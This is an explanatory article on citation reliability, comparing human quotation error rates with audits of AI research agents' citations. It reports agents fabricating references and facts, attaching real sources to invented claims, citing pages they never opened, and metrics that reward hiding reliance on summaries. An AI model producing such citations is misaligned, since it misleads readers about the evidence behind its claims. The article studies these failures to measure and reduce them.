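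Publishing a correction may not help much. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. Of these articles, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral, and only 40 rejected it. About two thirds of the articles (404) cited the critique as though it supported the effect.

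Some of those authors had probably not read the critique or had misunderstood it. But the category is broad, and most of the articles that affirmed the effect mentioned it only as something to avoid in an experiment, citing the critique as a reference. Readers convinced by the critiques would also have had little reason to mention the effect again, so their change of mind doesn't show up in the citations. Anyone tracing a claim still can't tell a citation to a refutation from a citation to evidence without reading both the citing and the cited document.

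### How often human citations are wrong

Researchers tend to map claims that already look doubtful, so these networks don't show how often citations fail in general. Medical researchers have studied that question since the 1980s by taking references from journals and comparing each statement with its cited source. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 such studies, covering 32,074 "quotations", which are any statements that rest on a cited source, whether or not they repeat its words.

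An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the source seriously fails to support the statement, made up 8.0% of quotations. Minor errors, such as referring to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, made up 7.8%. In the 18 studies that looked for them, 5.3% of quotations were secondary, meaning that the author cited an intermediary, such as a review, for somebody else's finding.

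Results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5 to 46%. The checkers agreed fairly well in the seven studies that measured agreement, with an average kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Human authors don't seem to be getting better at quoting sources accurately. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a total error rate of 25.4%, and the same researchers' newer analysis reported 16.9%, but the drop comes from a change of method. Many of the original studies counted errors per reference, although an article may cite the same reference several times. The newer analysis estimates the number of quotations instead. When Baethge and Jergas applied this correction to the 28 older studies alone, the rate was 17.0%. They found no trend over the period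 covered by the studies.

About one error in six quotations is a reasonable human baseline for judging the citations of AI research agents, if the checkers apply similar standards. That rate applies to single links, but errors accumulate along a chain. If 8% of links had major errors and the errors were independent, a chain of five links would be free of them only about 66% of the time (0.92⁵). This is a rough guide, because authors copy references and misreadings from one another, so errors in real chains are not independent.

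### What the counts leave out

Studies of whole claim networks are rare because they take so much reading. Puy and colleagues screened more than 6,800 search results, over half of which didn't contain the claim, then followed up the references in the rest. *Micropublications* (2014) proposes that authors and databases record claims and their supporting sources in a common machine-readable form, which would spread the work of building networks like Greenberg's. Research agents might also do some of the tracing.

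Hand coding involves judgements that affect the totals. Puy and colleagues accepted a citation only if it appeared in the sentence making the claim or directly after it, so an author who put references at the end of a paragraph could appear to have cited nothing. Greenberg acknowledges that people may reasonably interpret the same statement differently, which is a particular problem when a coder must decide whether a paper "confirms" a claim or merely mentions it.

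When some documents can't be obtained, it is still possible to calculate how much they could change the result. The unsupported share of paths would stay at 80% for food and 60% for water if all the missing irrigation documents contained data, and would rise to 91% and 71% if none did. Letrud and Hernes were missing a larger share of the citing articles for one of the Hawthorne critiques, retrieving 141 of 176.

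Evidence that spreads without citations is harder to allow for. An expert may learn a sound figure from a colleague and repeat it with a poor reference or none, and policy documents rarely cite sources for the irrigation figures. Puy and colleagues found works from 1974 and 1990 whose calculations came close to 70%, but no document in the network cites them. The number could have come from calculations like these and then been repeated without its source.

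To allow for that possibility, the researchers recalculated both figures from the data and models they could find. For food, they multiplied area by yield to get the output of irrigated and unirrigated land, and ran the calculation many times with values drawn from 13 datasets. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize was between 18 and 50%, and it was below 40% in 80% of the simulations. Most of the uncertainty came from disagreement over the area of unirrigated cropland, with estimates ranging from 700 million to 1,600 million hectares. Since the calculation covers only two grains, it can't directly test a claim about all crops.

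For water, Puy and colleagues got the range of 45 to 90% by drawing values for 140 countries and adding them up. The middle 95% of the simulations lay between 70 and 85%, so the familiar figure is more likely to be too low than too high. They think both ranges understate the real uncertainty, partly because the water models all use the same map of irrigated land. At least four other maps exist, and their values for the same place can differ by a factor of up to 100.

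## Do the citations in AI research reports exist and support the claims?

A citation in a research agent's report fails if the source doesn't exist, is about a different subject, or is about the right subject but doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Evaluators have tested agents for all three failures since 2025. Agents usually cite real sources on the right subject, but those sources often don't support the agents' claims.

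### A small report scored by hand

Suppose an agent writes a report on Lake Orn with five claims that need a citation. It cites the newspaper article (N), the book (B) and the geology paper (G) from the earlier example. It also cites a fisheries survey (F) and a ferry company's web page (X), whose address the agent made up.

| Claim | Cited source | Exists? | Relevant? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
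| The lake is 212 metres deep | N | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (same claim) | B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rock around it is granite | G | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trout numbers have halved since 1990 | F | Yes | Yes | No, it reports a fall of a quarter |
| The lake is closed to motorboats | None | – | – | – |
| A ferry has crossed it since 1890 | X | No | – | No |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentences they are attached to. Three of the five citations do, so precision is 60%. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting source. Only two of the five claims do, the ones about the depth and the rock, so recall is 40%.

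Precision and recall reward different behaviour. If the agent deleted its citation of F, precision would rise to 75% and recall would stay at 40%. If it cited only N for the depth, precision would fall to 50%, but the reader would lose nothing because B took the figure from N.

Recall is the standard measure of citation quality according to *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes through the models inside an agent. But several tests report precision instead, under the name "citation accuracy". One is *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks. Its scoring program has a language model list each statement in a report with the link cited for it and merge any duplicates. The program then downloads the pages, and a model decides whether each one supports its statement. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sets out the formulas, in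 which a pair is one statement with one link:

```
citation accuracy   = average over tasks of (supported pairs / all pairs)
effective citations = supported pairs in all tasks / number of tasks
```

Because accuracy is an average over tasks, a report with two citations counts as much as one with a hundred. Claims without a citation don't enter either formula, so an agent could leave most of a report unsourced and still score 100% for accuracy.

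### Do the cited pages exist?

Systems tested on DeepResearch Bench in 2025 scored 78 to 94% for accuracy, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026). Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they assume that a checker can retrieve the cited pages. To test that assumption, the researchers used answers from ten of these systems and collected new answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields.

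The audit covers more than 200,000 links by its authors' count, with 53,090 from the first collection and 168,021 from the second. (The paper's figures for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the larger number probably includes other systems in the dataset that the results leave out.)

A program requested each page. If the server returned an error or didn't answer, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy, because the page must once have existed, and hallucinated if the archive had none. They did not count error 403 as a dead link, since it usually means the site is blocking automated visitors.

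| System | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
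| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Together, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simple search. Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent hallucinated a smaller share than most of the search models did, so the combined rate doesn't show that research agents are worse in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect the system. They also take stale links as a sign that a model searched the web, although it could have memorised an old address during training.

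The paper calls its hallucination rates lower bounds, but the true rates could also be lower, because the audit counts a real page's address as hallucinated if the page went offline before the Wayback Machine copied it.

For the ExpertQA answers, the paper reports only the total share of dead links, which was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the three models, the share varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

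Dead links are fairly easy to remove. The researchers gave the same three models a link checker called urlhealth and let them correct their citations while answering 435 of the questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, still had 7.5% dead links because it kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. urlhealth tests only whether an address works, so a model can pass this test by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

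### Why academic search tools seldom invent references

Tay writes in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that academic search tools such as Elicit, Undermind and SciSpace almost never invent references. Most of them search their own database of papers, so they can check every reference against a complete list. The open web has no such list, and its pages appear and disappear.

Tay describes a design that makes an invented reference almost impossible. The database numbers each passage, and the language model receives the passage with its number. When the model writes a sentence, it adds only the number, and an ordinary program replaces it with the full reference. If the model makes up a number, the program finds no match and flags it. Companies seldom publish these details, so Tay can only suggest that the best tools do something similar. The design doesn't check whether the passage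 supports the sentence.

In medical tests, the type of tool made a large difference to whether references were real. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chat tool except OpenEvidence, a medical search service, returned invented references. The paper suggests that OpenEvidence may use the search functions of existing medical collections instead of having a language model generate the references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic recommendations and found that 7.1% were invented and only 49.3% were correct in every detail.

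The number of references requested may also affect how often AI tools invent them. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, found no invented references in any tool's lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh place in a list.

General research agents also differ widely in citation accuracy. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article in a medical journal, cites a 2025 test by Keplinger and colleagues in which five agents wrote a dermatology review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable and about 70% were completely correct, but more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy. For the Gemini and Perplexity agents, 47 to 50% of references had fake authors or titles.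 Wong, Ong and colleagues report these figures second-hand. They ran only a brief demonstration of their own, in which they checked every citation and found no errors.

A real reference can also fail to support its claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three models access to ten biomedical databases and audited the citations in their answers. Only 35 of 4,863 identifiers were invented, but 15.9% of the real citations did not support their claims, as judged by GLM-5.1, one of the three models. One answer stated that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the text named the correct trial, but the PubMed ID it gave was for an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

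### Do the pages support the claims?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, put 14 models through all three tests. Each model worked as a research agent with web search and wrote reports on questions from two existing test sets. A program then matched every sentence to its citations and scored each match on three measures:

- **Link Works:** the cited page opens.
- **Relevant Content:** a judge model finds that the page and the sentence are about the same topic.
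- **Fact Check:** a judge model finds that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. Contradicted, missing and uncertain facts all fail.

Among the 11 commercial models, 94 to 100% of links worked and 81 to 96% of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77% of citations passed the Fact Check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest. A quick inspection of GPT-5.4's citations would be misleading, because practically all its links worked and 94% of the linked pages were relevant, but only 48% of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to.

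The scoring is strict, so these results don't mean that half the claims had no support. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The program also scores each source separately, so a sentence that takes one fact from each of two pages can fail both checks even if the pages together support it completely.

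The researchers then changed how much searching two of the models could do. A tool call is a single action such as running a search. These are the Fact Check scores at each limit:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

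Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, but Fact Check scores fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. The paper reports the mean of these two falls as about 42%. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude lost 28%.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model mixes up its sources when it has more material to combine. Longer searches may also lead an agent to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The general direction is more trustworthy than the exact curve. The number of citations behind each score is missing from the tables, and Claude's results at ten calls would fit a sample of only 39 citations. GPT-5.4 also scored higher in the main test, where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 calls, than it did here at any limit above two calls.

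More reading can help. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) gave a small model greater exposure to its sources without changing the model, and the share of cited claims that those sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. An agent might therefore do better to read more of each source than to collect more sources.

### Comparing every statement with every source

Checking only the cited pairs of statements and sources can't show whether the agent had a better source available. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building two matrices for each answer, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source. The support matrix, which a judge model fills in, has a 1 wherever a source supports a statement, whether or not the statement cites it.

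In the Lake Orn report, X drops out because the program can't read it. Suppose that the book also mentions the granite and the motorboat ban, and that the fisheries survey mentions the ban:

```
             Citation matrix     Support matrix
             N  B  G  F          N  B  G  F
Depth        1  1  0  0          1  1  0  0
Rock         0  0  1  0          0  1  1  0
Trout        0  0  0  1          0  0  0  0
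Motorboats   0  0  0  0          0  1  0  1
Ferry        0  0  0  0          0  0  0  0
```

Three cells have a 1 in both matrices. Citation accuracy is these three divided by the four citations, or 75%, up from 60% when the dead link counted. Citation thoroughness is the same three divided by the six cells in the support matrix, or 50%. Thoroughness resembles recall, but an answer scores higher for citing every source that supports a claim, even if one would be enough.

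Three more measures use the sources. Unsupported statements are those that no listed source supports, here the ones about the trout and the ferry, or 40%. Uncited sources are those that the answer lists but never cites. Source necessity is the share of listed sources needed to support every statement that at least one of them supports. In the Lake Orn example, the book alone would be enough, so the measure counts the geology paper as unnecessary, even though it is the better source for the rock.

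The other three measures concern the text of the answer. The framework measures the share of statements relevant to the question and, for debate questions, records whether the answer presents only one side and whether it does so with complete confidence.

Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems. The results for deep research modes, and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, date from 27 August 2025:

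| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| YouChat ARI | 62.9% | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

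GPT-5 Deep Research did best overall, but about one in five of its citations failed. It also gave one-sided answers to 55% of the debate questions. YouChat ARI cited nearly every source that could support a statement, along with many that couldn't, so its thoroughness was very high but its accuracy was low.

Some of the figures look doubtful. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. For three of the systems, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements sum to exactly 100%, although the two measures have different definitions and denominators. A mistake in the table seems more likely than a coincidence, so the unsupported shares need particular caution.

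### How reliable are the automated judges?

All these support scores rely on language model judges, because people can't check tens of thousands of citations by hand. Venkit and colleagues had two people repeat 100 of the support checks and found a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's results, which they call moderate agreement. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but don't report how often it agreed with people.

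Two judge models can agree and still share the same mistakes. When Jeong had a model from another company judge the citations, the share judged not to support their claims fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. On a sample of 118, the two models agreed with a kappa of 0.755, but their agreement with human checkers was only 0.29 and 0.51. The checkers weren't medical experts, so the disagreements don't prove that the models were wrong, but they show why a second model's agreement isn't enough to confirm the first model's judgments.

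The definition of support can matter more than the choice of judge. Jeong's first judge classed 37.4% of the real citations as supporting their claims and 46.7% as partly supporting them, so the models' citation precision is about 84% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't. A claim that drops a "may" from its source, like the ones Wang and colleagues studied, could be counted as supported or unsupported. This is one reason not to rank agents by comparing percentages from different studies.

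Random mistakes by a judge also make agents look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good citations and accepts 10% of bad ones. An agent with 90% good citations would score 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while an agent with 50% would score 50%. The 40-point difference between them would shrink to 32 points.

Human labels are imperfect too. *DeepFact* (2026), a test of programs that verify research reports, attributes most of its verifier's remaining disagreements with other datasets to differences in how people labelled the claims. It therefore publishes a reason with each label, so that others can challenge and correct the label.

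Ordinary software bugs can also distort the results. Jeong's first audit overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold because it treated temporary refusals from a busy server as missing records. In about 11% of cases, the program also gave the judge a fragment of a reference instead of a claim, and the judge marked those citations as unsupported. Jeong fixed both bugs before calculating the final rates.

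Paywalls cause a more lasting problem, and the studies handle them differently. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link, Rao and colleagues don't count pages that return error 403 as dead links, and Venkit and colleagues exclude the roughly 15% of pages that their program couldn't read. Many of the blocked pages in Rao and colleagues' audit belonged to academic publishers, so the checks are least complete for scholarly articles, which are often the primary sources.

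Pages also change between the agent's visit and the evaluator's. The Medscape page on physician suicide, for example, described the same estimate as reliable at one time and impossible at another. An evaluator who saw a different version from the agent could reject an accurate citation or accept an inaccurate one. To check the citation fairly, the evaluator needs the version the agent read.

These rates will soon be out of date. The newest models in these citation audits came out in the first half of 2026, so later agents may do better. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) still used GPT-5 and other models of its generation. It describes errors including missing pages, blocked pages and agents that rely on short search previews without opening the source.

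### What a perfect score can hide

Even a perfect judge with access to every page would approve the worst claim in the Lake Orn report, that the lake is 212 metres deep. The newspaper and the book cited for it both exist and both state that depth. Citing both raises the report's scores for precision and citation thoroughness. But the figure in both sources traces back to the encyclopedia's unsourced sentence, and the only survey found a different depth.

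None of the three tests checks where the cited page got its information. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a list of 24 references from a study by Oppo's AI team. Several links were dead, which a link checker would catch. Others led to reviews instead of the original research, and these citations could pass every test if the reviews repeated the claim. The tests can also favour the weaker source. If the agent had cited the depth survey for the 187-metre figure and the survey's website blocked automated visitors, Onweller and colleagues' program would have recorded a failed link.

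## Where inside a research agent does a claim lose its source?

A citation in a finished report can fail because one model misread the page, another dropped the reference from its notes, or another attached the wrong reference while writing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August 2026, traced sentences back through three research agents to find where each error began. The agents were Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which in May 2026 were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench.

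All three divide the work similarly. A search engine finds pages, and a searcher condenses them by copying out snippets or writing a summary. A researcher turns the searcher's output into notes with citations. An orchestrator directs the other components and assembles the notes into the final report. AI-Q adds a planner that writes the outline, and MS-Agent adds a reporter that drafts the chapters.

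The orchestrator therefore writes about pages it may never have read, and a claim can lose its source at every handover. The searcher can add something to a summary that isn't on the page. The researcher can merge facts from three pages into one sentence and cite only one of them. The orchestrator can rephrase the sentence and drop the citation. AI-Q's orchestrator can also retrieve a list of titles and web addresses, which lets it cite a page based on its title alone. In MS-Agent, the notes use internal reference numbers that the orchestrator is supposed to replace with web addresses. It sometimes fails to, and the finished report then cites a number that readers can't look up.

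### Testing one component at a time

The study compares each component's output only with the text that component received, and it assumes that this input is correct. If a searcher invents a fact and the researcher repeats it faithfully, only the searcher fails. GPT-5 mini acts as the judge and takes each sentence that needs a citation through these steps:

1. Copy out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
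2. Work out which citations belong to each passage and discard the passages that have none. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. Find the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

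A program checks that the copied passages occur in the input, and the judge tries again if they don't. Snippets get a simpler test of whether the full page supports them, because a passage can mislead out of context.

AI-Q made all four errors:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The researcher invented commands for resizing a Google cloud system on a schedule and cited real documentation that doesn't contain them. |
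| Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator took a point about how investment models reveal what they focus on from a note that gave no source for it. |
| Uncited output | The orchestrator paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter from a note that cited the letter, but left out the citation. |
| Insufficient citations | The orchestrator took figures on central banks' reserves from a note citing one World Bank document and cited a different one. |

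A hallucination in this sense is a claim that doesn't match the input, though it may still be true. In a sentence about what Japanese consumers would pay for safer food, AI-Q's orchestrator made points that its input didn't support, but some of them do appear on the cited page. Those points may have come from the model's training. Someone checking the report against the page could approve them even though the agent didn't take them from its notes. According to Yu and colleagues, such additions often occur when a report's required structure calls for information that the search didn't find, and the model fills the gap from memory.

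Graduate students labelled 50 of AI-Q's sentences by hand to check the automatic test. Two students judged each sentence (kappa 0.71), and a third settled disagreements. The test gave the same label as the students for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62) and found the same supporting passages for 75%. Because the test and the students disagreed on about one label in four, small differences between components are unreliable. The students didn't label any sentences from MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit.

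### Error rates by component

The researchers ran each system on 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per component from each task. These are the shares of sentences or snippets with an error:

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
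| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components did best when they condensed one page at a time. AI-Q's summaries each cover all the results for a query, and they had far more errors than the single-page summaries in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. The choice of model also matters. TrajectoryKit, which uses the small open model gpt-oss-20b for every job, made many more errors than MS-Agent.

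The type of error also differs between the researcher and the orchestrator. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's errors and none of the orchestrator's. The most likely explanation is that both systems give the orchestrator a stronger model than the researcher, since hallucinations dominate at every stage of TrajectoryKit. This explanation wasn't tested by swapping the models.

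### Tracing an error back from the final report

Many faulty notes never reach the reader, so error rates by component don't show which component causes the most errors in the final report. The researchers therefore started from sentences in the final reports that had no adequate citation and traced them backward. They tested each sentence first at the component that wrote the report. If it passed, they tested the component that had written the supporting passages, and continued until a test failed or they reached a web page.

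In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator, 14.8% at the researcher and 0.4% at the searcher. MS-Agent's errors were split between the orchestrator (52.6%) and the reporter (47.4%), and all of TrajectoryKit's arose at the orchestrator.

The method attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to its orchestrator, even though its researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because the orchestrator can leave out a bad note, whereas its own mistakes go straight into the report. The method also raises the orchestrator's share, because tracing stops at the first component found to have failed. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator did something wrong, and some of those sentences may also rest on faulty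 notes.

About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, in which the claim matched the notes but the reference was missing, incomplete or unfounded. These are easier to repair than invented claims because the supporting text is often still in the agent's records. Hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors, and its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

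Errors from earlier components are harder to spot because they can come with citations to real articles. In one AI-Q run, the searcher summarised articles about a US Space Force office that coordinates activity between Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentions. The researcher repeated this claim and attached the URLs of real articles. The orchestrator then passed it on with three citations, so an invented claim appeared to be sourced, much as in the xkcd comic.

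Rewriting can also hide a fabrication. The orchestrator condensed the made-up cloud commands into a general claim that the service supports scheduled limits, and kept the link to the official documentation. A reader who knew the service might have noticed the false commands but could easily accept the vaguer claim.

### Two small repairs

An experiment tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher agent's notes with the original snippets from the pages the notes cited. The other added "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's instructions.

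| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points without lowering the quality score. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the true gain could be noticeably smaller or larger.

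After the added instruction, uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. All citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%, so uncited input reliance and insufficient citations must have made up a larger combined share than before. The instruction apparently did more to make the orchestrator attach citations than to make it attach the right ones.

### Errors in earlier steps

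A research agent also makes claims in its intermediate steps, and a mistake there can misdirect the rest of the search. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checked these claims, along with the final reports, for six agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI and Salesforce. Between 10 and 15% of the claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. A further 7 to 21% had support in a retrieved document but cited a different one. These rates don't represent ordinary use. The researchers chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other agents had struggled with them, and designed the other 25 to have no answer.

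Zhan and colleagues then looked for chains in which one false claim led to another. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the work. This is compatible with the finding that most of AI-Q's errors arise at the orchestrator, because Zhan and colleagues counted only errors that led to others, whereas the AI-Q figure covers every faulty sentence in the final report, each attributed to the last component to go wrong. The links between errors are also partly guesswork, because many were inferred from one claim logically implying another, and an agent could have made both mistakes separately.

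Under 2% of the agents' planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. But on questions with a definite answer, failures in most of the agents most often began with an invented statement in an intermediate summary.

The same study reports that agents prefer evidence that occurs often. Among highly relevant groups of similar passages, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. But the study counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a large group has more chances to be counted as used, which could explain at least part of the difference.

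An agent can reach a correct final answer through unsound work. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 complete records of agents at work and had experts mark the harmful errors. Such errors appeared in 67.7% of all records and in 36.9% of those where the agent succeeded. Relative to how often each step occurred, errors were much more frequent when the agent made a decision or wrote its answer than when it searched.

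The error typically begins when an agent starts to treat a guess as settled. To detect this, one checking program keeps a ledger that records where each claim first appears, where the agent first relies on it, which later steps reuse it, and whether the evidence for it is direct, weak, missing or conflicting. The program counts an unsupported idea as an error only once the agent builds on it, since trying out ideas is a normal part of research. Using the ledger improved results by up to 30 percentage points compared with asking a model to find the mistakes.

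### Citing a source the agent never opened

The test of single components checks only whether a component carries forward the citations in its input, not whether those citations are good. An agent that relays a citation to a document it hasn't opened can therefore pass the test, even though relaying that citation is the problem.

*The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes a case involving Alicia, a personal agent that Hector Ouilhet Olmos built to work with his private notes. Alicia wrote that courage requires vulnerability because a person has to feel the body's signal of fear instead of suppressing it, and cited his note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Alicia had not retrieved that note. It had taken the idea from its own earlier summary, which credited the note. The note contained only the book's publication details and a general remark about feeling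 and thinking, which Alicia had also written. The reader saw a reference to a neuroscientist, but the claim came from Alicia's earlier summary, and the note cited there did not support it.

A reviewer then examined 33 citations from the agent's answers without knowing which model had written them. Twenty were relayed, twelve were direct and one was unclear. The intermediate document had supplied the whole claim in sixteen of the relayed citations and part of it in the other four.

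| Support in the cited note | Relayed (20) | Direct (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 6 |
| Partial | 7 | 1 |
| None | 6 | 5 |
| Not inspected | 5 | 0 |

Direct citations had full support more often, but five of the twelve had no support, so retrieving a document does not guarantee that the agent will cite it correctly. The reviewer saw only excerpts of the notes, so support may exist elsewhere in them.

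This audit shows that relayed citations happen but provides little evidence of how common they are. It covers one agent and its answers to only three prompts. The agent's builder is also its only user and designed the study. A single reviewer made the judgements, nobody settled the doubtful case, and the notes and answers are too private to publish.

Another of Alicia's answers handled the same situation well. It first stated that the information came from a summary, then named the sources that the summary credited. The citation-counting program gave this answer a zero because it looked only for references in brackets. An agent scores better on such a measure by hiding that it relied on a summary.

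Jiao and colleagues call a report hearsay when it reaches the agent through an intermediary that did not itself establish the fact. They point out that a phrase like "X told me" doesn't reveal whether X knew the fact first-hand. A relayed citation reveals even less, because it doesn't mention X at all.

### Citing a page from its search preview

Many agents cite pages after seeing only a search result, which usually includes a short extract. This is less serious than relaying, because the extract comes from the cited page, but the agent can miss a qualification further down the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often agents opened the pages they cited on 65 research questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page that it had opened. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol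 opened 28%.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and Claude Opus 5.5 about 1%, but these figures aren't comparable with those for other agents because Anthropic encrypts its search results, so the researchers couldn't see how much of each page the models had already received. An agent called QUEST visited 74% of its cited pages, but a second model read each page for it and returned only an extract.

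The same researchers gave two models the full text of the documents that their reports had cited and told them to keep each conclusion within the evidence. The share of conclusions that omitted an important qualification, or distorted the evidence more seriously, fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less, so agents apparently need both.

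### What an agent should log

Ouilhet Olmos proposes a record for each claim that lists separately the document the agent took the claim from (the claim supplier) and the document the agent cites (the credited source). The record also states who wrote any intermediary text, whether the agent retrieved the credited source, what support that source contains, and how many hops separate the answer from the source. The Damasio citation has two hops, one to Alicia's summary and one to the book note.

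Suppose a research agent reads the travel guide (T) from the Lake Orn example and copies its reference to the geology paper (G). The record would look like this:

```
Claim:             Lake Orn is 212 metres deep
Claim supplier:    travel guide (T), full page read
Credited source:   geology paper (G)
G retrieved:       no
Hops:              2  (report → T → G)
Support in G:      not checked
```

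A reader can see from this record that the agent should either open G or cite T, but can't tell from the finished report, which names only G.

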